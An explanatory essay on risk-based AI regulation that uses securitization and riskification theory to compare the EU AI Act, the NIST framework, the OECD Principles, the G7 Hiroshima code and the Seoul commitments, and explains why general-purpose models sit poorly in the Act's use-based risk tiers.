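# Risk-based regulation in international AI instruments and the riskification of catastrophic AI risk

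## Securitization, riskification and risk-based regulation explained

Risk-based regulation scales duties and supervision to the estimated risk of an activity. Its language is common in international texts on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act, a binding law of 2024, sorts many uses of AI into risk tiers, each with a fixed set of duties. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers organisations a voluntary procedure for identifying and reducing risks. Related wording appears in the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income democracies; in the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments issued in 2023 under their Hiroshima Process; in the safety commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit; and in Chinese rules on AI.

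The dangers range from familiar ones, such as a hiring tool that discriminates, to possible catastrophes, such as help with building a biological weapon or the loss of human control over an advanced system. One criticism of the shared vocabulary of risk is that it turns possible catastrophes into routine compliance and so weakens the case for restraint, meaning the choice not to build, train or release a system, or to do so more slowly. The reply is that risk language makes restraint possible, because it gives officials something to measure and a legal ground for acting on it. Scholars of international security use the term "riskification" for casting a danger as a risk to manage instead of a threat to stop. They developed the idea in work on climate change, years before the argument about AI.

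### Securitization

Riskification is a variation on securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the central text of the Copenhagen School of security studies. Securitization means presenting an issue as an existential threat so that exceptional measures become acceptable. The theory treats security as something people do with words and does not address whether the danger is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) explains that a successful securitization shows only that the portrayal persuaded people.

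The theory has five parts. A securitizing actor, usually a political leader or an official body, makes the claim. The referent object is the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake, traditionally the state. The existential threat is what endangers it. Exceptional measures are steps that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy, force or bypassing legislatures. The audience accepts or rejects the claim. Until the audience accepts it, the actor has only made a securitizing move.

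In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In securitization terms, the actors are the researchers and company heads who signed it, the referent object is humanity (theorists call this larger scale macrosecuritization), the threat is extinction, and the audience is governments and the public. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as threat-based for these reasons, and because it ranks AI with nuclear war. But the statement proposes no measures, exceptional or otherwise, and it uses the word "risk" rather than "threat".

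Copenhagen School theorists mostly distrust securitization. Wæver warned that states may exploit it to enlarge their own power, and Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) note in *Variations of riskification* that it moves decisions away from democratic procedure and towards executives and security agencies. Desecuritization is the reverse process, which takes an issue out of threat language and back into ordinary politics. A reader who shares the theorists' distrust will see little to regret in the absence of threat language from AI law. Criticism of risk language instead assumes that a few dangers would justify an exceptional response.

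### Riskification

By 2012 several writers had argued that risk was the new security, and that governments had made exceptional measures permanent and extended them to hypothetical dangers. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued instead that turning an issue into a question of risk is a separate kind of speech act, with its own grammar, advantages and dangers. He tested the idea by rereading the literature that claimed climate change had been securitized.

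His model keeps the overall structure of the older theory but replaces most of its parts. *Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius, 2025), a doctoral thesis on EU policy, sets out the three elements.

*Conditions of possibility for harm* replace the existential threat. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an enemy about to attack, whereas a condition of possibility is a circumstance that allows harm to arise, perhaps years later or perhaps never. For AI, a rival army's autonomous weapon would be a threat, while poor testing, weak laboratory security and a market that rewards early release would be conditions. Corry calls the resulting politics "second-order" because it addresses what makes harm possible rather than a particular enemy.

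In riskification, a *governable referent object* replaces the object to be defended in securitization. Its safety depends partly on its own properties, so the people in charge try to change those properties. For example, a council cannot stop the rain that puts a city at risk of flooding, but it can alter the drains and the building code.

*A long-term governance programme* replaces exceptional measures. It may consist of laws, guidelines, assessments and cooperation. It aims to mitigate risk and has no natural end, since the conditions that make harm possible rarely disappear.

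Scholars who use the model disagree about whether a risk can be existential. Lingevičius places risk below the existential threshold, as a lesser and more distant concern than a threat. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens*, by Mees and Surian (2023), describes a risk as a long-term danger that may well be existential but is uncertain. If Lingevičius's usage is right, calling extinction a risk already treats it as a lesser concern, and half of the charge against risk language is true by definition. Corry's distinction depends on the kind of cause involved, direct or constitutive, and doesn't limit the size of the harm. His version is more useful here because it leaves the effect of risk language open to investigation.

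### Threat security, risk security and normal politics

Corry compared risk mainly with threat, though he also meant his framework to clarify the logic of normal, non-securitized politics. Later work treated ordinary policymaking as a third logic and examined it more closely. Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, used this three-part framework to study how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for a changing climate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted it for AI, distinguishing the three logics as follows.

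| | Threat security | Risk security | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people present the issue | A direct, existential danger to something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm to something governable | A matter that government can measure and adjust |
| What they propose | Defence against an external threat | Better governance and more resilience | The most benefit overall, through trade-offs with other goods |
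| What the framing justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precaution and safety margins | Accepting some harm in exchange for other goods |

The bottom row matters most. A safety margin is protection beyond what the expected case requires, such as a dyke built higher than any flood on record. Officials who build one have decided in advance not to weigh up each flood separately. In normal politics, they would weigh the expected damage against the cost of the dyke, the view from the houses behind it and other uses for the money. Critics who complain that an AI rule lets regulators weigh a possible catastrophe against innovation are therefore describing normal politics. Riskification in Corry's sense would give precaution some priority over that weighing.

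The word "risk" in a legal text is therefore very weak evidence of what kind of regulation the text contains. A text that uses the word often may be a precautionary programme for a grave danger or product regulation of the kind that covers toasters. Conversely, Rhinard and colleagues found risk-oriented securitization in their three countries that officials presented as "business as usual".

Mees and Surian distinguished the logics using a list of markers that Rhinard and others had drawn up in 2021 for the research project to which the Dutch study belongs. The markers of riskification include words such as "resilience", "probability" and "precaution", risk scientists and insurers as the leading actors, and risk models as tools. Those of threat include the words "survival" and "emergency", military officials and surveillance. The risk tools on the list also include existing sectoral policies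 with a "risk twist", so riskification can be hard to distinguish from normal politics. Applying the list to 19 Dutch policy documents and seven interviews, Mees and Surian found signs of riskification in flood policy but none in policy on heat and drought, which means one government had handled effects of the same changing climate under different logics. The AI Act could likewise riskify one class of systems and treat another as ordinary products, which is a reason to judge such laws provision by provision.

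Whether riskification raises or lowers an issue's standing also depends on where the issue started. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as an existential threat will see it as a step down, but it is a step up for an issue that had no security standing before. Englund and Barquet (2023), in *Threatification, riskification, or normal politics*, traced such a rise in Swedish climate adaptation policy, where extreme weather in 2005 began to move a non-political subject towards riskification. The criticism that risk language has demoted catastrophic AI risk holds only if the subject once had a higher standing, which is doubtful for most legislatures.

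### Two applications to AI

Lingevičius studied how the EU's institutions defined security in their AI policy between 2018 and 2024, using interviews and discourse analysis of policy documents. He added international engagement to Corry's three elements because the EU presents AI risk partly as a matter of its own place in a global contest. He concludes that the EU did riskify AI. Its risk categories grade the harm that policymakers imagine to fundamental rights and the democratic political system, and they describe a long-term, future-oriented security problem. He calls the object of protection "agentic security", the human capacity to keep control and decision-making power over present and future AI. He argues that the governance programme is technocratic, meant to provide safety through routines, standard measures, expert judgement and responsibility spread over many bodies.

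That last finding partly supports the claim that risk language makes catastrophe routine, and is close to the related complaint that audit paperwork can displace control. The support is only partial because Lingevičius found routine in the EU's programme as a whole, which concerns rights and democracy far more than mass casualties. His framework also compares riskification with securitization but not with normal politics, so it can show how EU officials constructed AI as a risk, but not that the result differs from ordinary market regulation. And because he treats the EU as a single actor, leaving out lobbyists, member states and disputes between institutions, his study cannot show who wanted a given category or who wanted it softened.

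Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells included normal politics in their analysis. They applied 30 codes to 25 US "speech acts" (official documents, statements by scientific and technical groups, and press articles from CNN and the *New York Times*). Some codes came from the theory, and others were added after a first reading. They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. The code "security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "control" 659, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

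"Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, but the ratio varied by pairing. It was more than nine times as common next to "regulation" (66 joint occurrences against 7), between seven and eight times as common next to "control" (106 against 14), and about two and a half times as common next to "militarization" (27 against 11). Regulatory talk therefore leans heavily towards risk, as the theory predicts. But "militarization" also appeared more often with "risk" than with "threat", so counting the word "risk" would be a poor way to detect the risk logic. The code "catastrophic" occurred 41 times with "control", 19 times with "regulation" and never with "militarization". In these texts, at least, people who spoke of catastrophe did so in terms of governance.

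Individual documents differed sharply. In President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the contrast mainly to institutional mandates, since a security commission focuses on adversaries and a White House policy office on policy problems. They also consider the party in power, because most of the threat-based documents date from the first Trump administration, but call the evidence inconclusive. Their main comparison can't separate the two explanations because the documents differ in both mandate and date.

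Only two of the 25 texts fitted normal politics, one of them a 2024 State Department statement. The two researchers had searched for government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so ordinary policy was unlikely to enter the sample. The low count therefore doesn't show that Americans rarely treat AI as ordinary policy. Both researchers work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the study, and they endorse the risk logic as a policy.

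The Biden order is the article's most instructive case because it does not fit the article's own categories. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read it as risk-based securitization because it links AI to national security and treats it as exceptional. But they later remark that one of its central duties, which required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on training and test results, fits comfortably within normal politics, as similar duties do in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries. The order would therefore be classified differently depending on whether one looked at the rhetoric of its preamble or the duties it imposed.

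### When the logics mix

That case is an example of a general objection. Odeyemi (2021), in *Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security*, reports two common criticisms of Corry's framework. The first is that the logics of risk and threat overlap, so analysts cannot adopt one and exclude the other. The second is that riskifying an issue may be counterproductive.

There is good evidence that securitization and riskification intersect. Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, examined 388 UN and EU documents on climate adaptation, dated 1972 to 2023, and interviewed officials. They looked at the language, the instruments in use, and whether experts or higher political and military authorities took the lead. The UN framed climate change as a long-term risk and influenced the EU's adaptation policy, while the EU occasionally carried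 threat language back into the UN. Neither organisation kept to one logic. Lingevičius's results are similarly mixed. He finds that the EU frames AI as an "Other" in an antagonistic relation to humans, although riskification was supposed to do without an antagonist.

Theorists have mostly responded by loosening the scheme. Barquet and colleagues treat threat, risk and normal policymaking as ideal types on a scale, with degrees of riskification in the middle. This departs from Corry, for whom risk politics was not a form of securitization. The drawback is that an analyst can place almost any document somewhere in the middle of the scale, so calling it riskified explains little.

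Securitization, riskification and risk-based regulation can still be distinguished by whether they justify a measure as a response to an emergency, as a precaution or by a favourable balance of costs and benefits. A reader can usually tell which justification a measure rests on, even when one document contains all three. The justification does not predict the results, though. Barquet and colleagues studied climate adaptation in Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen, where riskification should have justified generous safety margins. They found technocratic programmes with limited urgency that depoliticized climate risk and, in their judgement, may hinder more radical measures. Water problems in four mid-sized cities differ greatly from the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), but these cases show that measures justified as precautions can become routine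 administration.

### Risk-based regulation and three claims about it

Riskification is a way of presenting an issue, whereas risk-based regulation is a technique for handling one. A government can use the technique without any talk of security, for example by inspecting dirty restaurants more often than clean ones. EU institutions have applied risk instruments to food safety, flood management, terrorism and climate. Lingevičius, drawing on scholars of regulation, stresses that the approach defines how much harm is tolerable and how far government should intervene to keep harm at that level, rather than trying to eliminate it. Some risk therefore always remains after the safeguards are in place (residual risk), and somebody has to declare it acceptable. This is a sensible way to limit effort when the risk is a flawed hiring tool, but who declares the risk acceptable, and how, matters much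 more when the harm could happen only once and to everyone.

The criticism of risk language in AI governance combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the vocabulary spread from text to text, which can be checked against the texts' wording, dates and drafting history. The second is that the vocabulary normalizes catastrophe, meaning that it leads people to treat a possible catastrophe as a matter for routine procedure. Testing this requires looking at where the texts mention catastrophe and what duties they attach to it. The third is that the vocabulary weakens restraint. This is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing what governments and companies did with what they would have done if they had spoken of threats, or said nothing.

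One of these claims can be true without the others. Instruments that use the same words may contain very different rules. Routine regulation can also be restrictive. Medicines agencies refuse drugs and aviation authorities ground aircraft under settled procedures, without anyone declaring an emergency. Even if AI law were shown to treat catastrophic risk as a routine matter, it would still be unclear whether its procedures include the power to refuse or stop an activity.

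That suggests four questions to ask about any provision, whatever terms it uses. Can it stop a system, or only attach conditions to one? Does the developer, an outside assessor, a regulator or a court decide? What is the decision based on, such as a measured capability, a list of forbidden uses or a manager's sense of what is acceptable? What happens if the developer goes ahead anyway?

The reporting duty in the Biden order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, does badly on these questions. The government set the threshold, and the duty produced information, but a developer that reported alarming test results had met its obligation and could carry on. The one-sentence statement on extinction does no better, because its language is grave but it contains no provisions to which the questions could apply.

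## How risk vocabulary moved between the EU, NIST, the OECD, the G7 and the Seoul summit

OECD governments agreed on risk management for AI almost two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and much of the risk vocabulary in AI instruments comes from standards unrelated to AI. The usual account is that the EU devised the risk-based approach to AI and other governments copied it, with NIST sometimes added as a second source. Fry (2025), for example, writes in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that Australia, Canada and the United States "quickly followed the example" of the AI Act. This account is partly true of fixed risk tiers, but its dates are wrong for the rest of the vocabulary.

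### Six instruments

The oldest of these instruments is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, and the OECD Council revised it in November 2023 and May 2024. Within weeks of its adoption, G20 leaders, including China's, welcomed principles drawn from the text. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but adherents are expected to do their best to follow them. By December 2023, the adherents were the 38 member states and eight others, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, according to the secretariat's five-year review for the Council (OECD, 2024).

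The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), the EU adopted it on 13 June 2024 and it entered into force on 1 August. It binds any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Of the six instruments, only the AI Act provides for fines on companies that breach their duties. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. In 2026, EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

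In January 2023, NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Tabassi, 2023) as voluntary guidance for organisations of every size and sector. No regulator enforces it, and nobody certifies compliance with it.

The G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct on 30 October 2023. Both are voluntary and address organisations that develop advanced AI systems. In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean hosts of the AI Seoul Summit announced. The commitments are not enforceable in court, and no state is a party to them.

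In the same month, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. It binds the states that ratify it, and each of them then decides what to require of companies.

### What the OECD had already agreed in 2019

Principle 1.4(c) of the OECD's 2019 text called on everyone who develops or operates AI to continuously apply "a systematic risk management approach to each phase of the AI system lifecycle", covering risks that included privacy, digital security, safety and bias. An expert group of more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD had used the idea before, since the preamble refers to an earlier recommendation on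 managing digital security risk.

So the demand for a management process did not start with the EU or NIST. The OECD governments did not, however, sort AI systems into tiers or ban any of them. The closest they came to setting a limit was to say that systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which they did not define.

The definition of an AI system is the best-documented borrowing from the OECD. NIST says it adapted its definition from the OECD's 2019 recommendation and from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology. The Commission's 2021 proposal shares the OECD's phrase "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The final AI Act and the Council of Europe convention then adopted the OECD's revised definition of November 2023. That last claim comes from the OECD review, and the secretariat had an interest in showing its own influence, but anyone can confirm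 it by comparing the texts.

In NIST's definition, AI systems "generate outputs such as" predictions and recommendations. The same four words appear in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, but this does not show that NIST borrowed from the EU, because the ISO/IEC standard that NIST credits contains nearly the same phrase.

A shared definition shows that the drafters were reading one another's work, which makes it plausible that they also borrowed risk language but does not prove it. A definition determines only which systems a text covers, and the evidence on risk itself is thinner. The OECD secretariat reports that NIST's framework builds on the OECD Principles and on a 2022 OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, which is meant to make risk assessment sensitive to context. It adds that the scheme featured in the EU institutions' work on the AI Act, but does not identify any clause that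 the EU took from it.

The OECD also took up ideas from elsewhere, and one of them bears directly on the charge that risk language makes catastrophe routine. In their 2024 review, OECD officials proposed a new clause in light of discussions about humans losing control over AI systems, a main topic at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The clause that ministers adopted calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or decommission systems that risk "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour". It does not mention loss of control, and its wording is broad enough to cover a faulty parking app. The wording makes an extreme danger sound ordinary, but the clause also adds a voluntary safeguard, since the 2019 principles had no provision for shutting a system down.

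### ISO 31000 and product safety

ISO 31000 is a general guideline on risk management from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and organisations use it for many kinds of risk, including fraud and fire. NIST copies its definition of risk management word for word: "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". NIST also follows ISO 31000 in treating the effects of AI as positive or negative, as opportunities or threats. NIST adapted its measure of risk, which combines the size of the harm with its likelihood, from a 2016 White House circular on how federal agencies manage information. NIST names both sources in its text.

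The EU's borrowing is less explicit. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) analysed Article 9 of the Commission's proposal, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management system, and concluded that the prescribed process seems to draw on ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety provisions into product standards. The inference rests on resemblance, but it is a good one because the final Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, almost exactly as Guide 51 does.

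Of the two sources of this vocabulary, ISO 31000 starts from an organisation's objectives, while Guide 51 starts from the people a product might hurt. A company following ISO 31000 may legitimately worry about lawsuits and reputation. It can therefore satisfy that standard while doing little to protect people from its products, and its conduct will still count as "risk management". Fry objects that nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm from some AI technologies, so they involve deep uncertainty rather than risk in either standard's sense. This objection is strongest for catastrophes that have never happened.

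Dhiman presents the managerial standards as a sequence: ISO 31000 supplied the general vocabulary, ISO/IEC 23894 adapted it to AI, NIST turned it into four functions, and ISO/IEC 42001 made it into a management system that auditors can certify. This sequence helps show how the ideas relate, but it oversimplifies the history. Schuett recorded in 2022 that ISO was drafting ISO/IEC 23894 at the same time as NIST was drafting its framework.

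Fixed tiers belong to a separate, legal tradition that is also older than the AI Act. Fry traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers promoted it as a remedy for over-regulation. The EU adopted it in food safety rules after the mad cow disease scandal. Australia's financial regulator adopted it in 1999, 25 years before the AI Act, so Australia is a poor example of a country that learned the approach from the EU.

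### The Takasaki agreement

The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they agreed that AI regulation should be "risk-based and forward-looking", as Sustainable Investor's *G7 Ministers Outline Actions to Contain AI Risks* reported. They also wanted it to "preserve an open and enabling environment" for AI development.

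The G7 meeting is the most likely place for the EU to have exported its vocabulary. EU lawmakers had reached a preliminary deal on a new draft of the AI Act that same week. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, took the meeting's outcome as proof that the EU was "definitely not alone in this", according to TRT World. Japan, which chaired the meeting, had a different aim. Its industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, hoped the group would choose "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation". The second half of that phrase seems to describe the AI Act.

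Both could be satisfied, because the ministers also recognised that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". They varied widely. CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI* describes a range from strict, comprehensive laws to guidelines for single sectors. The ministers had agreed on the term "risk-based", but it can describe either a statute with fines or a voluntary checklist.

Five weeks before the G7 ministers met, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Reuters' *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023) quoted the reply that pausing was "not the right response" and that innovation should continue within "guardrails". The appearance of risk-based regulation and the rejection of a pause in the same news report is weak evidence that one caused the other, since governments with no risk vocabulary might also have rejected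 a pause. Italy, a G7 member, had forced ChatGPT offline under data protection rules the month before and lifted the ban only on the eve of the meeting.

### What the texts share and what they lack

The table compares the six instruments on four elements of the vocabulary. Text in quotation marks is official wording, and the other entries are paraphrases.

| Instrument | Tiers | Management process | Thresholds | Proportionality |
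|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles (2019, revised 2024) | None | "systematic risk management approach" | None | Effort depends on "their roles, the context, and their ability to act" |
| EU AI Act (proposed 2021, in force 2024) | "high-risk AI systems", with a banned class above and lighter classes below | "a risk management system shall be established" | A training-compute figure above which the law presumes systemic risk | Duties increase with the tier |
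| NIST framework (2023) | None | "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization" | No fixed level; each organisation sets its own risk tolerance and should stop where risk is unacceptable | "flexibility to organizations of all sizes" |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | None | Developers identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across the lifecycle | None | Developers follow a risk-based approach |
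| Seoul commitments (2024) | None | Companies assess and manage risks across the lifecycle | Companies define when a severe risk becomes intolerable | Companies may withhold details if publication would do disproportionate commercial harm |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | None | States ensure that risks are identified, assessed, prevented and mitigated | None | Measures vary with context, severity and probability |

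Every instrument contains a risk management process, but only the EU's has fixed tiers. The process also has the longest history outside AI and is the easiest element for a government to accept, because it requires organisations to follow certain steps without fixing the result in advance. Proportionality also appears in every instrument, but with several meanings. Under the OECD's wording, a small firm with a dangerous system could argue that it owes less care because it is able to do less, an argument the EU's tiers would not allow.

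The OECD text predates the EU's proposal for the AI Act, and NIST built its framework on management standards that never contained tiers, penalties or binding force, so neither is a diluted copy of the Act. The EU took a vocabulary that had mostly been voluntary in AI policy and attached bans, fixed classes and fines to it. The G7 ministers at Takasaki, by contrast, knew what the EU was drafting and adopted the term "risk-based" without the tiers, penalties or binding force. The Hiroshima code, six months later, also leaves these out.

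Risk vocabulary can also gain legal force as it moves between instruments. Colorado's 2024 AI law recognised NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, so following this voluntary guidance would have strengthened a company's position in court. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026.

### How the words travelled

The evidence that risk vocabulary moved through shared drafters is strongest for the route from the OECD to the G7. A G7 (2023) ministers' statement of 7 September lists the OECD as a partner in the Hiroshima Process and endorses an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. The opening paragraphs of the Hiroshima code describe it as building on the OECD Principles. The EU takes part in the OECD's work, and the European Commission and the Council of Europe both belong to a coalition of eight intergovernmental bodies that the OECD co-founded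 to keep their AI policies compatible. These documents show that the same organisations were involved, but only drafting records could show that a particular official carried a clause from one draft to another.

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. arc42's *NIST AI RMF* lists crosswalks from the NIST framework to ISO/IEC 42001, the OECD Principles and the AI Act. These tables document links between frameworks, but mostly links made after the texts were finished. They therefore explain why compliance staff use the same words for different duties better than they explain where the words came from. Dhiman warns that crosswalks make the instruments look interchangeable when they differ in legal status, what they govern and what they mean by risk. For example, a bank that follows NIST may measure very little risk in its credit-scoring model,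 but the model is still high-risk under EU law because credit scoring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

*Interoperability* here means that different countries' rules are compatible enough for a company to work under several of them. Governments have repeatedly declared it a goal. The ministers at Takasaki stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks", as quoted in Daily Excelsior's *G7 countries advocate for global AI governance*, and an annex by the G7 (2023) set out an action plan for it. In 2024 the OECD added "interoperable governance" to the heading of one of its recommendations. These sources establish the goal, but its effect on any particular clause has to be inferred. The inference is reasonable, because governments that want compatible rules but will not adopt each other's laws have good reason to settle on terms that all of them can already accept, which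 favours "risk management" over a list of prohibited uses.

*Market pressure from EU law.* The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to set rules beyond its borders. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two, and foreign legislatures may then copy the rules. Schuett suggested in 2022 that the AI Act might have this effect, and Dhiman now treats it as established. The Act certainly applies to foreign companies, but its influence on foreign laws and policies is uneven. Canada's government acknowledged that its proposed AI and Data Act was aligned with the EU proposal, but it also named the OECD Principles and the NIST framework, and the bill lapsed in 2025. A Brazilian bill of 2023 classifies systems by risk much as the EU does, though the similarity alone does not establish EU influence. Britain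 and Israel drew on the OECD Principles and chose to regulate by sector instead of adopting EU-style risk tiers.

The Brussels effect explains very little about the six instruments in the table. It cannot explain an OECD text from 2019. None of the Act's duties applied yet when the G7 leaders issued their code or when the companies made their promises in Seoul, so at most both groups were anticipating the law.

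The Seoul commitments are also hard to trace to the EU. Their distinctive element is each company's promise to define a threshold at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. The OECD and G7 texts contain no such threshold, and the EU's compute figure triggers duties rather than marking a point at which to stop. NIST's framework comes closer. It leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance and advises halting development and deployment while a system's risks are unacceptable, but this is general advice, not a promise by named companies. The closest match is with policies that developers had written for themselves, such as those published by Anthropic in September 2023 and OpenAI that December. This origin is inferred from dates and similar content, not from a drafting record. But companies had also promoted risk language elsewhere. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute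 cites their 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in favour of risk regulation, under which a company evaluates the dangers of its own AI and chooses how to reduce them.

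## Risk tiers by use, and why general-purpose models do not fit them

The AI Act assigns its fixed risk tiers to uses of AI, not to the underlying technology. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page shows the tiers as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. A company finds its system's level by answering legal questions, few of which involve measurement.

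### The sorting procedure

The company first checks whether its product is an AI system in the legal sense, since ordinary software falls outside the Act. It must then establish the product's *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer that buys recruitment software.

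Article 5 forbids the use of AI for some purposes, including social scoring, and these need no further classification. For all other purposes, the next step is Article 6, which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces in full. There are two routes into the high-risk tier. The product safety route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Annex I lists the relevant laws, which cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices.

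The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A listed system can still avoid the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for a later assessment. Software that spots duplicate job applications could qualify. A listed system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, is always high-risk. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, documents its reasoning before launch and registers the system in an EU database. National authorities see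 the reasoning only if they ask for it.

Article 50 adds transparency duties for systems that might mislead people, and most of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of a customer service chatbot, which must display a notice at the start of the conversation that it is an AI system. No notice is needed where a reasonably well-informed person would find it obvious that the system is an AI. In the pyramid, these duties make up the "limited risk" level, but they can apply on top of the high-risk duties, as they do for a chatbot that interviews job applicants.

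All other systems are minimal risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* lists spam filters and AI in video games as examples, and the Act encourages only voluntary codes of conduct for them. Most AI falls into this category, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

### A list written in advance

A provider normally classifies its system without estimating the probability or severity of harm. Dhiman reports that scholars find the tiers largely static because classification depends on whether the intended purpose appears on a list that legislators have already drawn up. CV-ranking software, for example, is high-risk whether the employer has ten applicants a year or a million, and whether the software has passed every test for bias or has never been tested.

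The law firm Arthur Cox points out a similar consequence in the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026. Human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose or area of use. An employer that has a recruiter check every ranking has probably made unfair rejections less likely, but the software stays in the same risk tier. The four exemptions are the main exception, since they depend partly on how much a system influences a decision.

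Legislators assessed the risk earlier, when they wrote the list. Fry lists five tasks that every risk-based regulator faces, drawn from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin: deciding who or what is at risk, setting a tolerable level of risk, assessing risks, sorting them into categories, and linking the categories to resources. In the AI Act, the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states) did much of this once, for whole classes of products, and their decisions apply to individual providers.

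The European Commission must review the list in Annex III every year and may add new uses without a full legislative procedure, according to its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). However, Article 7 of the Act confines those additions to the eight existing areas. Those areas reflect the concerns about rights and ordinary safety that dominated the original proposal, and none covers biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI. A tool for designing viruses therefore has no obvious place on the list, and the Act does not apply to it at all if its maker developed it solely for scientific research.

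### One model in four tiers

Suppose a company trains one language model and four customers build products on it. Each product runs on the same *weights*, the numbers a model learns during training, which determine what it can do.

| Product | Tier | Consequence under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Minimal risk | No specific duties |
| Customer service chatbot | Limited risk | Users must know that they are dealing with AI |
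| CV screening for recruitment | High risk | Risk management, data checks, documentation, logging and human oversight, from December 2027 |
| Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment of people | Unacceptable risk | Ban on sale and use |

The CV screener does not qualify for the exemptions if it evaluates applicants, because that is profiling. Its provider must also show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements, but can do the assessment itself. Among the Annex III areas, only biometrics can require an outside assessor.

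The scheme works well for these four products. A wrongly filtered email is a nuisance, whereas a wrongly filtered job application can deprive someone of a career, and this difference comes from how the model is used rather than from its weights. But the scheme assigns no tier to the model itself. If the model can also explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, all four products have that ability unless a customer has managed to block it, and it does not affect any product's tier.

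### No single purpose

The sorting procedure starts from an intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular one. The Commission has tried to close part of this gap in its draft guidelines, which deal with general-purpose *systems*, products such as chatbot assistants that combine a model with an interface. If a provider presents such a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, and the whole system would be high-risk. Terms of service that forbid using the assistant for recruitment would not help a provider whose advertisements show it sorting CVs.

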